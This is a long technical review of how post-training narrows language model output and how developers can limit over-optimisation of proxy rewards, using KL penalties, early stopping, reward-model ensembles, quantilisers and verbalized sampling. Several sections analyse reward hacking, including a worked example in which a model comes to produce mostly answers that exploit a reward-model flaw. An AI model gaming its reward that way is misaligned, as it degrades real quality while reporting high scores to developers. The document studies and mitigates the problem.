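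Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also relied mainly on automatic checks. With pass/fail scores, the formula for the best possible model predicts no change in the balance among correct answers. The small losses of diversity are therefore weak evidence of what happens in training against a reward model that ranks one good answer above another. DPO, which does learn from such preferences, removed more than a third of the diversity that Instruct still had.

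Rewards may also have contributed to the loss of variety seen after supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models that wrote the Think examples, had gone through extensive reinforcement learning. If that made its answers more uniform, Think could have learned this by imitation, much as GPT-5.5 could learn about goblins from examples written by earlier models. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure how varied the teachers' answers were, so the size of this effect is unknown.

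The researchers attribute the different patterns of diversity loss on Olmo 3's Think and Instruct routes to the composition of the training data, but the routes differed in several ways at once, including the teachers, the presence of reasoning and the starting model. Both routes ended with similar diversity, at 38% for Think and 34% for Instruct. More varied training examples may therefore only delay the loss if the later stages stay the same. Supervised fine-tuning is the best-supported explanation for the loss on the Think route, while both fine-tuning and DPO mattered for Instruct. These results come from one family of 7-billion-parameter models, so they cannot establish the main cause for language models in general.

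### A procedure for tracing the cause

The two investigations suggest a sequence of steps, each of which narrows the list of possible causes. Someone outside the company that made a model can usually carry out only the first two steps, unless the company has released its checkpoints.

1. Turn the complaint into something countable, such as a word, a layout or the number of different ideas in 16 answers. Compare several releases.
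2. Split the results by system prompt, user setting and type of task. Compare rates per response, since a rarely used setting can produce most of the cases.
3. Measure the symptom in the pretrained model and after every later stage, with the same sampling settings. Where answers are checkable, repeat the measurement on correct answers alone.
4. If the symptom appears during supervised fine-tuning, search the examples for it. Record which models wrote them and what rewards those models had received.
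5. If it appears during reinforcement learning, compare the scores that each reward gave to outputs for the same task with and without the symptom. Then edit the symptom out of some answers and score them again. For DPO, check whether the preferred answer in each pair contains it more often than the rejected one.
6. Test prompts outside the suspected training condition, to see how far the habit has spread. Ask explicitly for alternatives too.
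7. Return to the last checkpoint without the problem and repeat the training with one suspected cause removed. Keep everything else the same, and repeat the run from several random starting points if possible.

The first six steps identify likely causes, but only the seventh tests one directly. Neither OpenAI nor Karouzos and colleagues report such a test. If the test costs too much for a large model, a smaller model trained on the same examples and rewards is a reasonable substitute. The developer should also check any newer model already in training, because it may use the same data or reward.

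## Deciding whether reduced variety is a fault

A developer who has measured a fall in variety still has to decide whether to reverse it. The fall does harm only if the missing answers were good and somebody needed them, which depends on the task and on how many people rely on the same model.

### The case for accepting it

Much of a pretrained model's variety consists of errors and irrelevant text. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the pretrained version of Llama 2 with its chat version on open-ended questions. For 434 controversial ones, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after post-training (1 would mean identical vocabulary). GPT-4's helpfulness rating of the answers rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5.

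On a second set of 50 questions, the researchers looked for content in the pretrained model's answers that the chat model had left out. The more of this content an answer contained, the less helpful it tended to be. The chat model also wrote much longer answers, and a single one often covered points that the pretrained model had spread over several. Someone who asks only once may therefore learn more from the chat model, despite its narrower range. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but many later models have gone through the same kinds of training.

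In some tasks, people want the same answer every time. A sum has one result. Two patients with the same condition and medical history should be told the same safe dose, and programmers on a shared project usually want all its code in one style. Adding variety indiscriminately can do damage in such tasks. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) tested general methods of increasing variety, such as asking for "a different answer". On questions with one correct answer, these methods produced about two different answers on average, at most one of which could be right.

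People also tend to like the narrower model's individual answers. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, says ordinary raters prefer tuned models' poems, prose and images because of their mode collapse. A developer who lowers average quality to add variety may therefore disappoint most customers.

But this conflict between variety and quality may be smaller than it looks. When Jain and colleagues measured GPT-4o's variety by vocabulary and its quality with a reward model, gains in one came with large losses in the other. The losses became negligible when they counted only differences that matter for the task and graded quality with a checklist for each prompt, although the losses remained more noticeable for small open models.

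### When many people use the same model

The case for concern starts from the number of users. A person who asks once for a cat's name has no reason to object to "Miso", but might if every cat in the street had the same name. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) puts the number of language model users at over a billion and says they most often want help with writing.

Shared mistakes are more serious than shared names. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes earlier work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same model and so make correlated errors. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same applicant is about one in ten million. If they all use one model that always makes the same decision about a given applicant,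 the chance is 20%. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but an applicant wrongly rejected by the shared model can't get a job with any of the ten employers.

Reduced variety hurts search and brainstorming even when only one person uses the model, because extra attempts are useful only if they differ. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured how much of the range of human answers models reach. They collected human answers to three tasks: finding new uses for an object, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human answer as covered if a model had produced something close to it in an embedding space.

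A second group of human answers, the same size as each model's sample, covered about 89% of the first group's. The five open models tested covered an average of 35% for new uses, 39% for unrelated words and 47% for fan fiction. Pooling answers from several models raised coverage, but each added model helped less, and the pool never matched the human figure. The models mostly missed unusual answers, such as stories with characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

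Some of the missing variety was not error. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage of new uses from 21% to 50%, while the share of model answers within the human range fell only from 97% to 92%, compared with 90% for the second human group. However, the coverage measure gives a poor human answer as much weight as a good one. The study shows that the models' answers are less varied than people's, but it did not compare models before and after post-training, so it does not show that training on a score caused the difference.

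### Questions on which people disagree

A model can represent several views by giving different answers on different occasions or by covering the main views in every answer. If it covers them in every answer, the answers may be nearly identical without any view being lost. Lake and colleagues found, for example, that the pretrained Llama 2 model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides. A tester should therefore read individual answers to a contested question before measuring how much they differ.

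An answer can sound neutral without covering the main views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality. An answer can sound balanced because it avoids the arguments altogether. In a user study by Jaques, extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer.

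Some views may be unavailable even on request. *POW* (2025), an audit of models' political range, found that most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. Developers may have good reasons to exclude some positions, but some of those in the second group are mainstream. The range widened with each version of Meta's Llama from 2 to 4, so it can change.

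The right baseline here is the set of views that people hold or consider defensible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this set depends on who proposed the views and who judged them reasonable. Developers should record both, and check minority views separately, because an average coverage score can be high even when they are missing.

### Effects on what people write

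*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, an early experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), supports both sides of the argument. They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had access to AI. Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (suitability for readers and publishers) than stories by people working alone. The least creative writers gained the most from access to AI ideas.

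The stories from both AI groups were also more alike than those written without AI. Their similarity to the rest of their group was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on a 100-point scale, roughly a tenth of the range among the stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using the tool but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

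Later studies mostly agree. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies comparing people who used generative AI with people who didn't, and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an increase of a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, then about 59% of the time a random AI-assisted work would resemble its peers more than a random unassisted work would resemble its own.

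Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to generate ideas for a specific problem, such as improving public transport. There were also signs that it persists after people stop using AI and occurs outside laboratories, but few studies tested either. De Rooij and Biskjaer interpret the results as a "reorganization of creative diversity" rather than a loss of creativity.

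The largest study concerns style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts and measured how much their writing complexity varied. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this variance declined in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, though it had already been falling in the abstracts. Growth in AI-written text predicted later declines in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news.

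The study's best-known figure, a 21–50% reduction in variance, comes from a separate experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 2,000 of these texts, all written before ChatGPT. The range covers only the statistically significant reductions, and variance rose in one combination of model, instruction and text type. Rewriting also made it harder for software to infer the writers' age, politics or personality, and the errors were skewed. For example, the software more often mistook Republicans for Democrats.

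Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserved the meaning, because 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to the originals. But Jaques found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. The studies used different texts, but the choice of measure may also matter. Whole-text embeddings measure meaning only roughly, as an earlier section showed, so a high similarity does not rule out a changed argument.

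These results all compare writing with AI to writing without it, so none of them isolates the effect of score optimisation. Padmakumar and He came closer in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), in which 38 writers produced 300 argumentative essays, a third of them alone, a third with the pretrained GPT-3 and a third with InstructGPT. The two models contributed similar amounts of text, but only InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more alike. The repetition came mainly from the model's text, and the writers' own text remained as varied as before. This suggests that post-training reduced the variety, but InstructGPT's post-training included both imitation of human answers and training on a reward, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

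AI can also help people find new ideas, so using it does not inevitably make work more similar. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open model, artists who adopted image generators contributed novel ideas faster than those who did not. Midjourney's initial release had concentrated most of the new ideas in a small group of contributors, but the contributors became more varied as open tools spread.

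### Whether developers have a reason to act

Branwen argues that inflexible writing persists because laboratories lack the motive to fix it, not the methods. Benchmarks score one answer at a time, and preference training rewards what is popular on average, so neither penalises a model that writes everything in one style. Poets and novelists are also a small market, while programming is lucrative and familiar to the people who build models. Branwen cites Midjourney's styling controls and the music service Suno, which replaced the model behind its monotonous lyrics, as evidence that the problem can be solved.

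Those examples also show that companies sometimes have a motive. But both companies sell creative products, so the examples don't show that the developer of a general chatbot has the same motive.

The argument would look weaker if major laboratories reported variety for each release and accepted lower preference scores to protect it. It would also look weaker if a laboratory seriously tried to restore variety and failed, because that would suggest that laboratories lack the methods to do so. In the essay, which discusses models from 2024, Branwen could name no benchmark that penalised mode collapse. Researchers have since built several, including *NoveltyBench*, and some members of Jain's team work at Meta. Yet Qiu and colleagues found that, in the open model families they followed, answers from the same model became more alike between 2024 and 2026. That trend fits Branwen's explanation,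 but the problem could also be harder to solve than he thinks.

### A decision table

The table below adapts the eight task types that Jain and colleagues distinguish. Nobody has established how large a fall in variety must be before it harms people, so the table's thresholds are starting points to adjust. A fall of a quarter would leave someone with six good ideas instead of eight.

Before applying a threshold, the developer should check that the drop in variety is larger than the normal difference between two batches of answers from the same model, and that it remains after excluding bad answers. If the model still gives good alternatives on request, changing the prompt or the interface may be enough. But anyone who accepts the first answer will still get the usual one, so the default matters most when reduced variety harms people other than the user.

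| Task | Acceptable answers | Who bears the cost of sameness | Baseline | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and arithmetic | One | Everyone, but only if the shared answer is wrong | The correct answer | Never for lost variety; act on lost accuracy |
| Mathematics and programming problems | One result, often several methods | People who make many attempts at hard problems | Reference model with the same length limit | A statistically clear fall in pass@k for the number of attempts people make |
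| Random choices | All the listed options | People who need an unbiased choice | The intended probabilities | An option comes up clearly more or less often than it should |
| Medical advice and code style | Few, set by evidence or house rules | People whose circumstances are unusual | Current guidance or the project's rules | The answer stays the same when relevant facts or rules change |
| Brainstorming and design | Many | The user, and groups whose members all use one model | Reference model and an equal-sized sample of people | A fall of a quarter in distinct good ideas |
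| Stories, jokes and names | Very many | Readers who see many users' work | Reference model and human writers | A fall of a quarter in distinct plots or jokes, or one name at twice its human share |
| Contested questions | Every defensible view with real support | People whose views are missing | Views collected from a broad group of people | A well-supported view disappears from answers, or the model won't explain it on request |
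| Editing a person's writing | As many as there are writers | The writer, and readers who value individual voices | The original texts | Any unrequested change of meaning, or a fall of a tenth in stylistic variance across writers |

Developers should apply the table to each task separately. Suppose training cuts the number of different answers to an arithmetic question from three to one, and the number of good gift ideas in 16 answers from ten to six. The first change is an improvement if the remaining answer is correct, while the second is a 40% loss that developers should act on. An average across the two tasks would count both as lost variety.

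## Limiting how hard the score is pursued

A proxy score is usually most reliable on answers like those the reference model already gives. Developers can therefore reduce the harm from a flawed score by optimising it less, even if they can't repair it. The methods in this section mainly address failure (a), in which individual answers get worse while the score rises.

### Choosing the KL penalty

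The standard restraint is a KL penalty of strength β. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that the quality lost to errors in the score grows exponentially with the size of the errors divided by β. A modest reduction in β can therefore cause a large loss of quality.

Suppose a reference model gives 1,000 answers to a prompt. Of these, 699 are ordinary (score 1, true quality 1), 300 are good (score 2, quality 2), and one exploits a flaw in the reward model (score 4, quality 0). The earlier formula for the optimal model gives these results:

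| β | Answers that exploit the flaw | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| 0.25 | 91% | 3.81 | 0.19 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 improves quality slightly, but halving it again ruins the model.

A developer can do the same calculation with real answers before training. The developer samples answers from the reference model, scores them with both the proxy and a held-out judge, and averages the judge's scores, weighting each answer by exp(proxy score/β). Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that estimates of the gain in proxy score usually settled within 1,000 answers per prompt, though small values of β needed more. Developers can also use this method to compare candidate reward models without training a language model on each.

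The estimate can miss rare exploits. If the exploit in the example appeared once in 100,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly not include it, yet the exploit would make up 42% of the optimal model's output at β = 0.2. The calculation also describes the optimal model, which real training falls short of. In tests on safety and summarisation, three common training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) scored substantially below the theoretical maximum for the same KL divergence. Picking the best of *n* answers came close to that maximum, but needed nearly 10,000 candidates per prompt at the highest divergences.

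It is therefore best to use the estimate to find a plausible range for β, then choose a value by training:

1. Pick four or five values of β, each about three times the last.
2. Train a model with each value until its score stops changing. A half-trained model can make its β look worse than it is.
3. Plot the held-out judge's ratings against β and choose the peak. If several values are too close to separate, take the largest, which keeps the model nearest to the reference.
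4. Check the chosen model with another judge, because the first has now influenced the choice.

The developer should also check that the penalty works as intended. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two common ways of estimating KL divergence from sampled answers. One is the plain log ratio of the two models' probabilities, and the other is a variant that fluctuates less. Both are correct on average, but training also depends on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the training loss.

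| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log ratio | Stable, and pushes the model in the correct direction | Unstable, with an average effect of zero |
| Lower-variance variant | Training collapsed | Stable, but pushes in a biased direction |

With the plain log ratio in the loss, changing β only adds noise, because the gradients from different answers cancel out on average. GRPO usually puts the lower-variance variant in the loss. Shah and colleagues got better results from the combination whose gradient has the correct direction, both on mathematics and on science questions unlike the training problems. They trained on automatically checked answers, so their results show which penalties work properly but not how well each one prevents a model from exploiting a learned score.

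A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can also limit how good the model becomes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, training against a single reward model required a penalty of β = 0.2 to eliminate the late fall in quality, and the resulting model was considerably worse than the best one available. The penalty restrains all movement away from the reference model, including changes that improve the answers.

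### Stopping early

A developer can also let training run and keep the checkpoint that the held-out judge rated highest. This requires no change to the training objective, and the only setting is how far ratings must fall before training stops. Because ratings fluctuate, a sensible rule is to stop once they have stayed clearly below their peak for several checkpoints. The main drawbacks are the time the judge needs and the discarded training after the peak.

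In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain geometrically why quality often rises and then falls. They describe a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, so each possible behaviour is a point in a space with flat walls. The proxy score and the true goal are directions in that space, and a small angle between them means they mostly agree.

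Suppose a walker is scored on distance travelled east, while the true goal is distance east plus distance north. The score rises fastest to the east and the true goal rises fastest to the north-east, 45° away. Walking east raises both until the walker reaches a wall that runs roughly south-south-east. The walker can still get further east by following the wall, but each kilometre east now also means two kilometres south, so the score rises by one while the true goal falls by one. The true goal starts to fall at the wall because the walker can no longer head due east, the direction that raises the score fastest.

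The same picture leads to a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest plausible angle between the score and the true goal. Training should stop when

gain in score / distance moved < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

In the example, sin 45° is 0.71. The walker gains 1 kilometre east per kilometre walked before the wall but only 0.45 along it. Because 0.45 is below 0.71, the walker should stop at the wall under the rule. If the wall ran east-south-east instead, the gain would be 0.89 and the walker could continue, since the true goal would still be rising.

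Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated worlds such as grids and decision trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of world, score and training pressure. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because the rule stops as soon as the reward would start to fall for any possible true goal within the angle θ, even if the reward for the actual goal would keep rising. For example, a walker whose true goal was south-east would have gained by following the wall.

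The guarantee depends on θ. If the developer had assumed that θ was 20°, the threshold would have been 0.34 and the walker would have continued past the wall. Expert judgements of the true reward can help estimate θ, but applying the rule also requires knowing how often the system takes each action in each situation. That is easy to calculate on a small grid but would take a great deal of computation for a language model. For now, the held-out curve is the practical way to decide when to stop a language model's training.

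### Scoring pessimistically with several reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer, others may not. A developer can train several and combine their scores in a way that penalises disagreement. Suppose three reward models score two answers:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.9, 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
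| B | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A wins on the mean and the median, while B wins on the two pessimistic rules. The minimum has no setting to adjust, but the other pessimistic rule requires the developer to choose how many standard deviations to subtract, and B wins here if that number exceeds 0.09. Choosing B is right if the third reward model detected a fault that the others missed, but if the third model is wrong, the developer has rejected the better answer.

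These rules require scores on a common scale, and separately trained reward models don't automatically share one. If the third model's scores were all 3 points higher, they would be 3.4 for A and 5.1 for B, and A would win under the minimum rule, 2.9 to 1.9. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small term to the reward models' training that pulls the scores of each pair of answers towards zero.

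*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports the most encouraging results. The researchers trained ensembles of five small reward models on preferences from a much larger gold model, whose score they treated as the true one, and reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. The true score never fell when they ranked answers by the lowest of the five scores, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance, but it did fall when they used the mean alone. Final quality was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the first two rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality, whereas a single reward model had needed a penalty 20 times as strong.

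Results with real human preferences are less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues also used ensembles of five reward models, and had a larger model judge summaries picked from up to 64 candidates. Summaries picked by a single reward model beat the reference model's 85.3% of the time. Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately raised it to 90%. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top, so the ensemble's diversity mattered more than pessimism.

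Some faults survived in every ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for overall quality, and lost many of their numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalise. An ensemble can therefore reward increasingly formulaic output, as it did with the lists.

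*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result when several language models judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but during long training it kept rising while accuracy fell. The theory of Monteiro Paes and colleagues predicts this, because adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they all share.

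Ensembles also need more memory and computation, because every member has to score every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs that need less, including reward models that share most of their parameters and methods that average the parameters of several models into a single model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from one trained reward model. But these lighter designs usually start from one pretrained model, so they lack the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein's experiments.

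### Choosing among good answers instead of taking the best

Someone selecting among a model's outputs can limit optimisation by not always taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantiliser for this purpose in a 2016 paper. A quantiliser ranks the possible outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, weighting each by how often the reference model produces it.

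Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantiliser is guaranteed never to give an output more than 1/*q* times as often as the reference model does. If the reference model exploits a flaw in the score once in 10,000 answers, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 does so at most once in 100. Picking the best of 10,000 candidates would exploit the flaw 63% of the time, if the exploit gets the top score.

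Picking the best of *n* also has a cap, since it can't make any answer more than *n* times as common. The best of 100 therefore has the same cap as a quantiliser that chooses at random from the top 1%. No other rule with that cap achieves a higher average score than the quantiliser, but the quantiliser needs several hundred candidates, while the best of 100 needs only 100.

The cap limits the quantiliser's average hidden harm to at most *k*/*q* if the score never underrates an output and the reference model's outputs have an average hidden harm of *k*. Carey proves that this guarantee no longer holds if the score can be too low by any amount as well as too high. In that case, only imitating the reference behaviour has a guarantee.

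Carey's experiments gave mixed results. Quantilisers imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with flawed scores: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. They did better on the true goal than fully optimised systems in all three. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, a quantiliser did much better at hopping, with *q* = 0.01, but somewhat worse at the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only to pinball. The systems learned from a limited number of demonstrations, and the resulting errors may have outweighed the benefit of choosing good ones.

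*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that the method takes a lot of computation and adds little safety, because a quantiliser becomes more dangerous as its capability rises above the reference model's. This describes the trade-off fairly, since lowering *q* raises both the score and the cap on harm. The cap is still useful to a developer who knows roughly how often the reference model does something unacceptable.

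Softened best-of-*n*, a smoother alternative, draws *n* candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/β), where β has the same effect as in the KL penalty. With scores of 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0 and β = 0.5, the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%. A very small β always selects the top candidate, and a very large one makes all candidates about equally likely.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses this rule's regret, which is how far the true quality of its choices falls short of the best possible. (The paper's β is the reciprocal of the one here.) In some cases where the reward model makes errors, the paper's upper limit on regret is lower for softened selection than for ordinary best-of-*n*. This doesn't prove that the regret itself is lower, but the paper's experiments also favoured softening, especially with poor reward models.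 If the reward model is accurate, the top-scoring candidate is the best, and softening only makes it less likely to be chosen. Developers should therefore choose *n* and β together by measuring held-out quality. This takes little extra computation because they can reuse one pool of scored answers for every combination.

### Penalising distance inside the reward model

A KL penalty responds to every change in an answer's probability, even if the change doesn't matter. A model that replaced "begin" with "start" everywhere would incur a penalty without having become better or worse. Miao and colleagues propose a penalty called IBL (information bottleneck latent regularisation), which ignores changes that don't affect the reward model's internal summary of an answer. It uses the bottleneck reward model and the Mahalanobis distance from their detector, described earlier. The training objective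 becomes

average score − γ × average distance from the reference model's answers

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. If γ is 0.1, an answer at a distance of 12 loses 0.8 more points than one at a distance of 4. Miao and colleagues prove that this is a form of pessimism, because it lowers the reward for answers in regions where the reference model provides few examples.

They compared IBL with a KL penalty on Llama 2, using the same bottleneck reward model for both. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to four sets of prompts:

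| Test prompts | IBL better | Tie | KL penalty better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 57.0% | 30.0% | 13.0% |
| AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | 40.6% | 40.8% | 18.6% |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 30.0% | 45.8% | 24.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 31.5% | 41.2% | 27.3% |

The extra freedom helped most on ordinary requests and much less on safety prompts. Against training with no penalty, IBL helped more on safety prompts. It won 39.2% to 16.3% on Anthropic-Harmless, but only 28.2% to 24.2% on Anthropic-Helpful, where the bottleneck reward model alone had stopped the visible exploits. Much of the method's overall advantage over ordinary training therefore comes from the reward model, not the penalty.

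The developer has to train that special reward model, run it on every answer and tune γ, preferably against a held-out judge. IBL can also discourage answers that are unusual because they are good.

### What restraint cannot do

Limiting optimisation can't make a model more varied than its reference model. If the reference model names nine in ten cats "Miso", even an infinitely strong KL penalty leaves that share at nine in ten. On Olmo 3's Think route, most of the diversity was lost before training used any score, so a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model would have preserved only what remained. A developer in that position needs a more varied reference model or a reward for variety.

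Ensembles and IBL protect variety even less than a KL penalty does. Whether an ensemble takes the minimum of several scores or IBL subtracts a distance, each answer still gets a single number, so without a KL penalty the optimal model gives only the top answer. Unlike a KL penalty, IBL adds no penalty for repeating a typical answer every time. The freedom that makes IBL attractive against failure (a) therefore weakens it against failure (b), and a developer worried about both should keep some KL penalty alongside it.

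Any restraint that limits harm also limits improvement. If the reference model finds a brilliant answer once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 can give that answer at most once in 10,000. How much improvement to give up depends on how much harm a bad answer would do. A service that gives medical advice may reasonably accept a lower average quality to avoid rare dangerous answers, but a tool that suggests gifts has much less reason to. Strong restraint is also harder to justify when the score comes from an automatic check that seldom makes mistakes.

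## Rewarding variety without creating a new score to game

A developer can get more variety than the reference model has by changing the prompt, the training data, the objective or the reward. These options are listed roughly from least to most work, so it makes sense to try a new prompt before retraining anything.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who traced part of the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text, propose a method called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. A collapsed model answers a request for one joke with its most likely joke, but its most likely answer to a request for a distribution is a range of jokes. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%, which moves the output further from the usual ones.

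The model writes these probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each answer, but they can still be informative. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 US states, averaged over ten attempts, were close to how often the states appear in a large pretraining corpus. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared models with people on nine tasks and found that a model's description of how a population would answer tended to be more accurate than the pattern in its repeated answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes this gap to post-training.

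On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of ordinary prompting. When Zhang and colleagues asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", three ordinary answers all continued with a woman named Elara vanishing. Verbalized sampling gave a friend's curt email, the death of the last star and a DJ collapsing at his turntables. People also rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

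| Task | One answer per request | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list accounts for 93% of the improvement, so asking for probabilities adds little, but for stories a plain list makes almost no difference. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many correct answers and found that asking for all the answers usually worked better than the original verbalized sampling prompt. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for all of them and 77.6% with verbalized sampling. Developers should compare both prompts on their own task.

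In tests by Zhang and colleagues, larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and their answers lost less quality. Asking for too many answers in one request also lowers quality, so the researchers asked for five at a time in their creative writing experiments.

Some researchers doubt that any change at this stage can work. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3 and concluded that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that answers stayed similar even at high temperatures, and that the markers that structure a chat add to the problem. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research in which, after preference training, all of a model's answers meant the same thing for 40–79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness.

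None of these experiments tested verbalized sampling. Karouzos and colleagues switched off written reasoning, and raising the temperature doesn't change the prompt. The most relevant evidence comes from Tulu 3, an open family of models with a checkpoint for each stage of training. On poems, the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model had a diversity of 45.4%. After preference training, ordinary prompting kept 24% of that diversity and verbalized sampling kept 67%. "Cannot be addressed" is therefore too strong, although verbalized sampling did not fully restore the diversity.

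To help users who ask in the ordinary way, a developer can have the product request five answers in the background and show the user one. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they simulated conversations about donating to charity, and the simulated donations became more like those of real people. The product should choose among the five at random, because a reward model may pick the same answer every time. Generating five answers costs about five times as much as generating one.

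### Fine-tuning on what people wrote

A model fine-tuned on varied examples should give varied answers. In September 2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reported that fine-tuning on human answers moved models towards the human level of variety, whether they had started below or above it. With enough data, all four models tested gave matching survey answers about as often as people did.

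The paper also proves a limit on the remaining error. The probability that two of the model's answers match differs from the probability for two people's answers by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the human and model distributions. If two people's answers to a survey question match 38% of the time and the divergence is 0.01 nats, two of the model's answers must match between 28% and 48% of the time.

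This guarantee is useful for short answers but not for stories. An error of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. The limit on the difference between two probabilities is then 2.2, which rules nothing out because they can never differ by more than 1.

The training data also came from the population the models were meant to match. A developer who wants varied stories would need stories that many people wrote in response to similar prompts. The experiments don't show that a general collection of human writing would work, and such a collection would also teach the model people's mistakes.

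Many developers fine-tune on text written by other models because it is cheaper. Karouzos and colleagues advise them to use several models with different training, instead of one or two. But the Olmo 3 results suggested that broader data may only delay the loss of variety. If so, the training objective has to change too.

### Changing what training aims for

The KL-penalised objective preserves the reference model's ratio between two equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues cancel that ratio by adjusting the scores, a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer chooses a threshold above which an answer counts as good. The good answer with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor. Every other good answer then receives the anchor's score plus a bonus of

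β × [log π_ref(anchor) − log π_ref(answer)]

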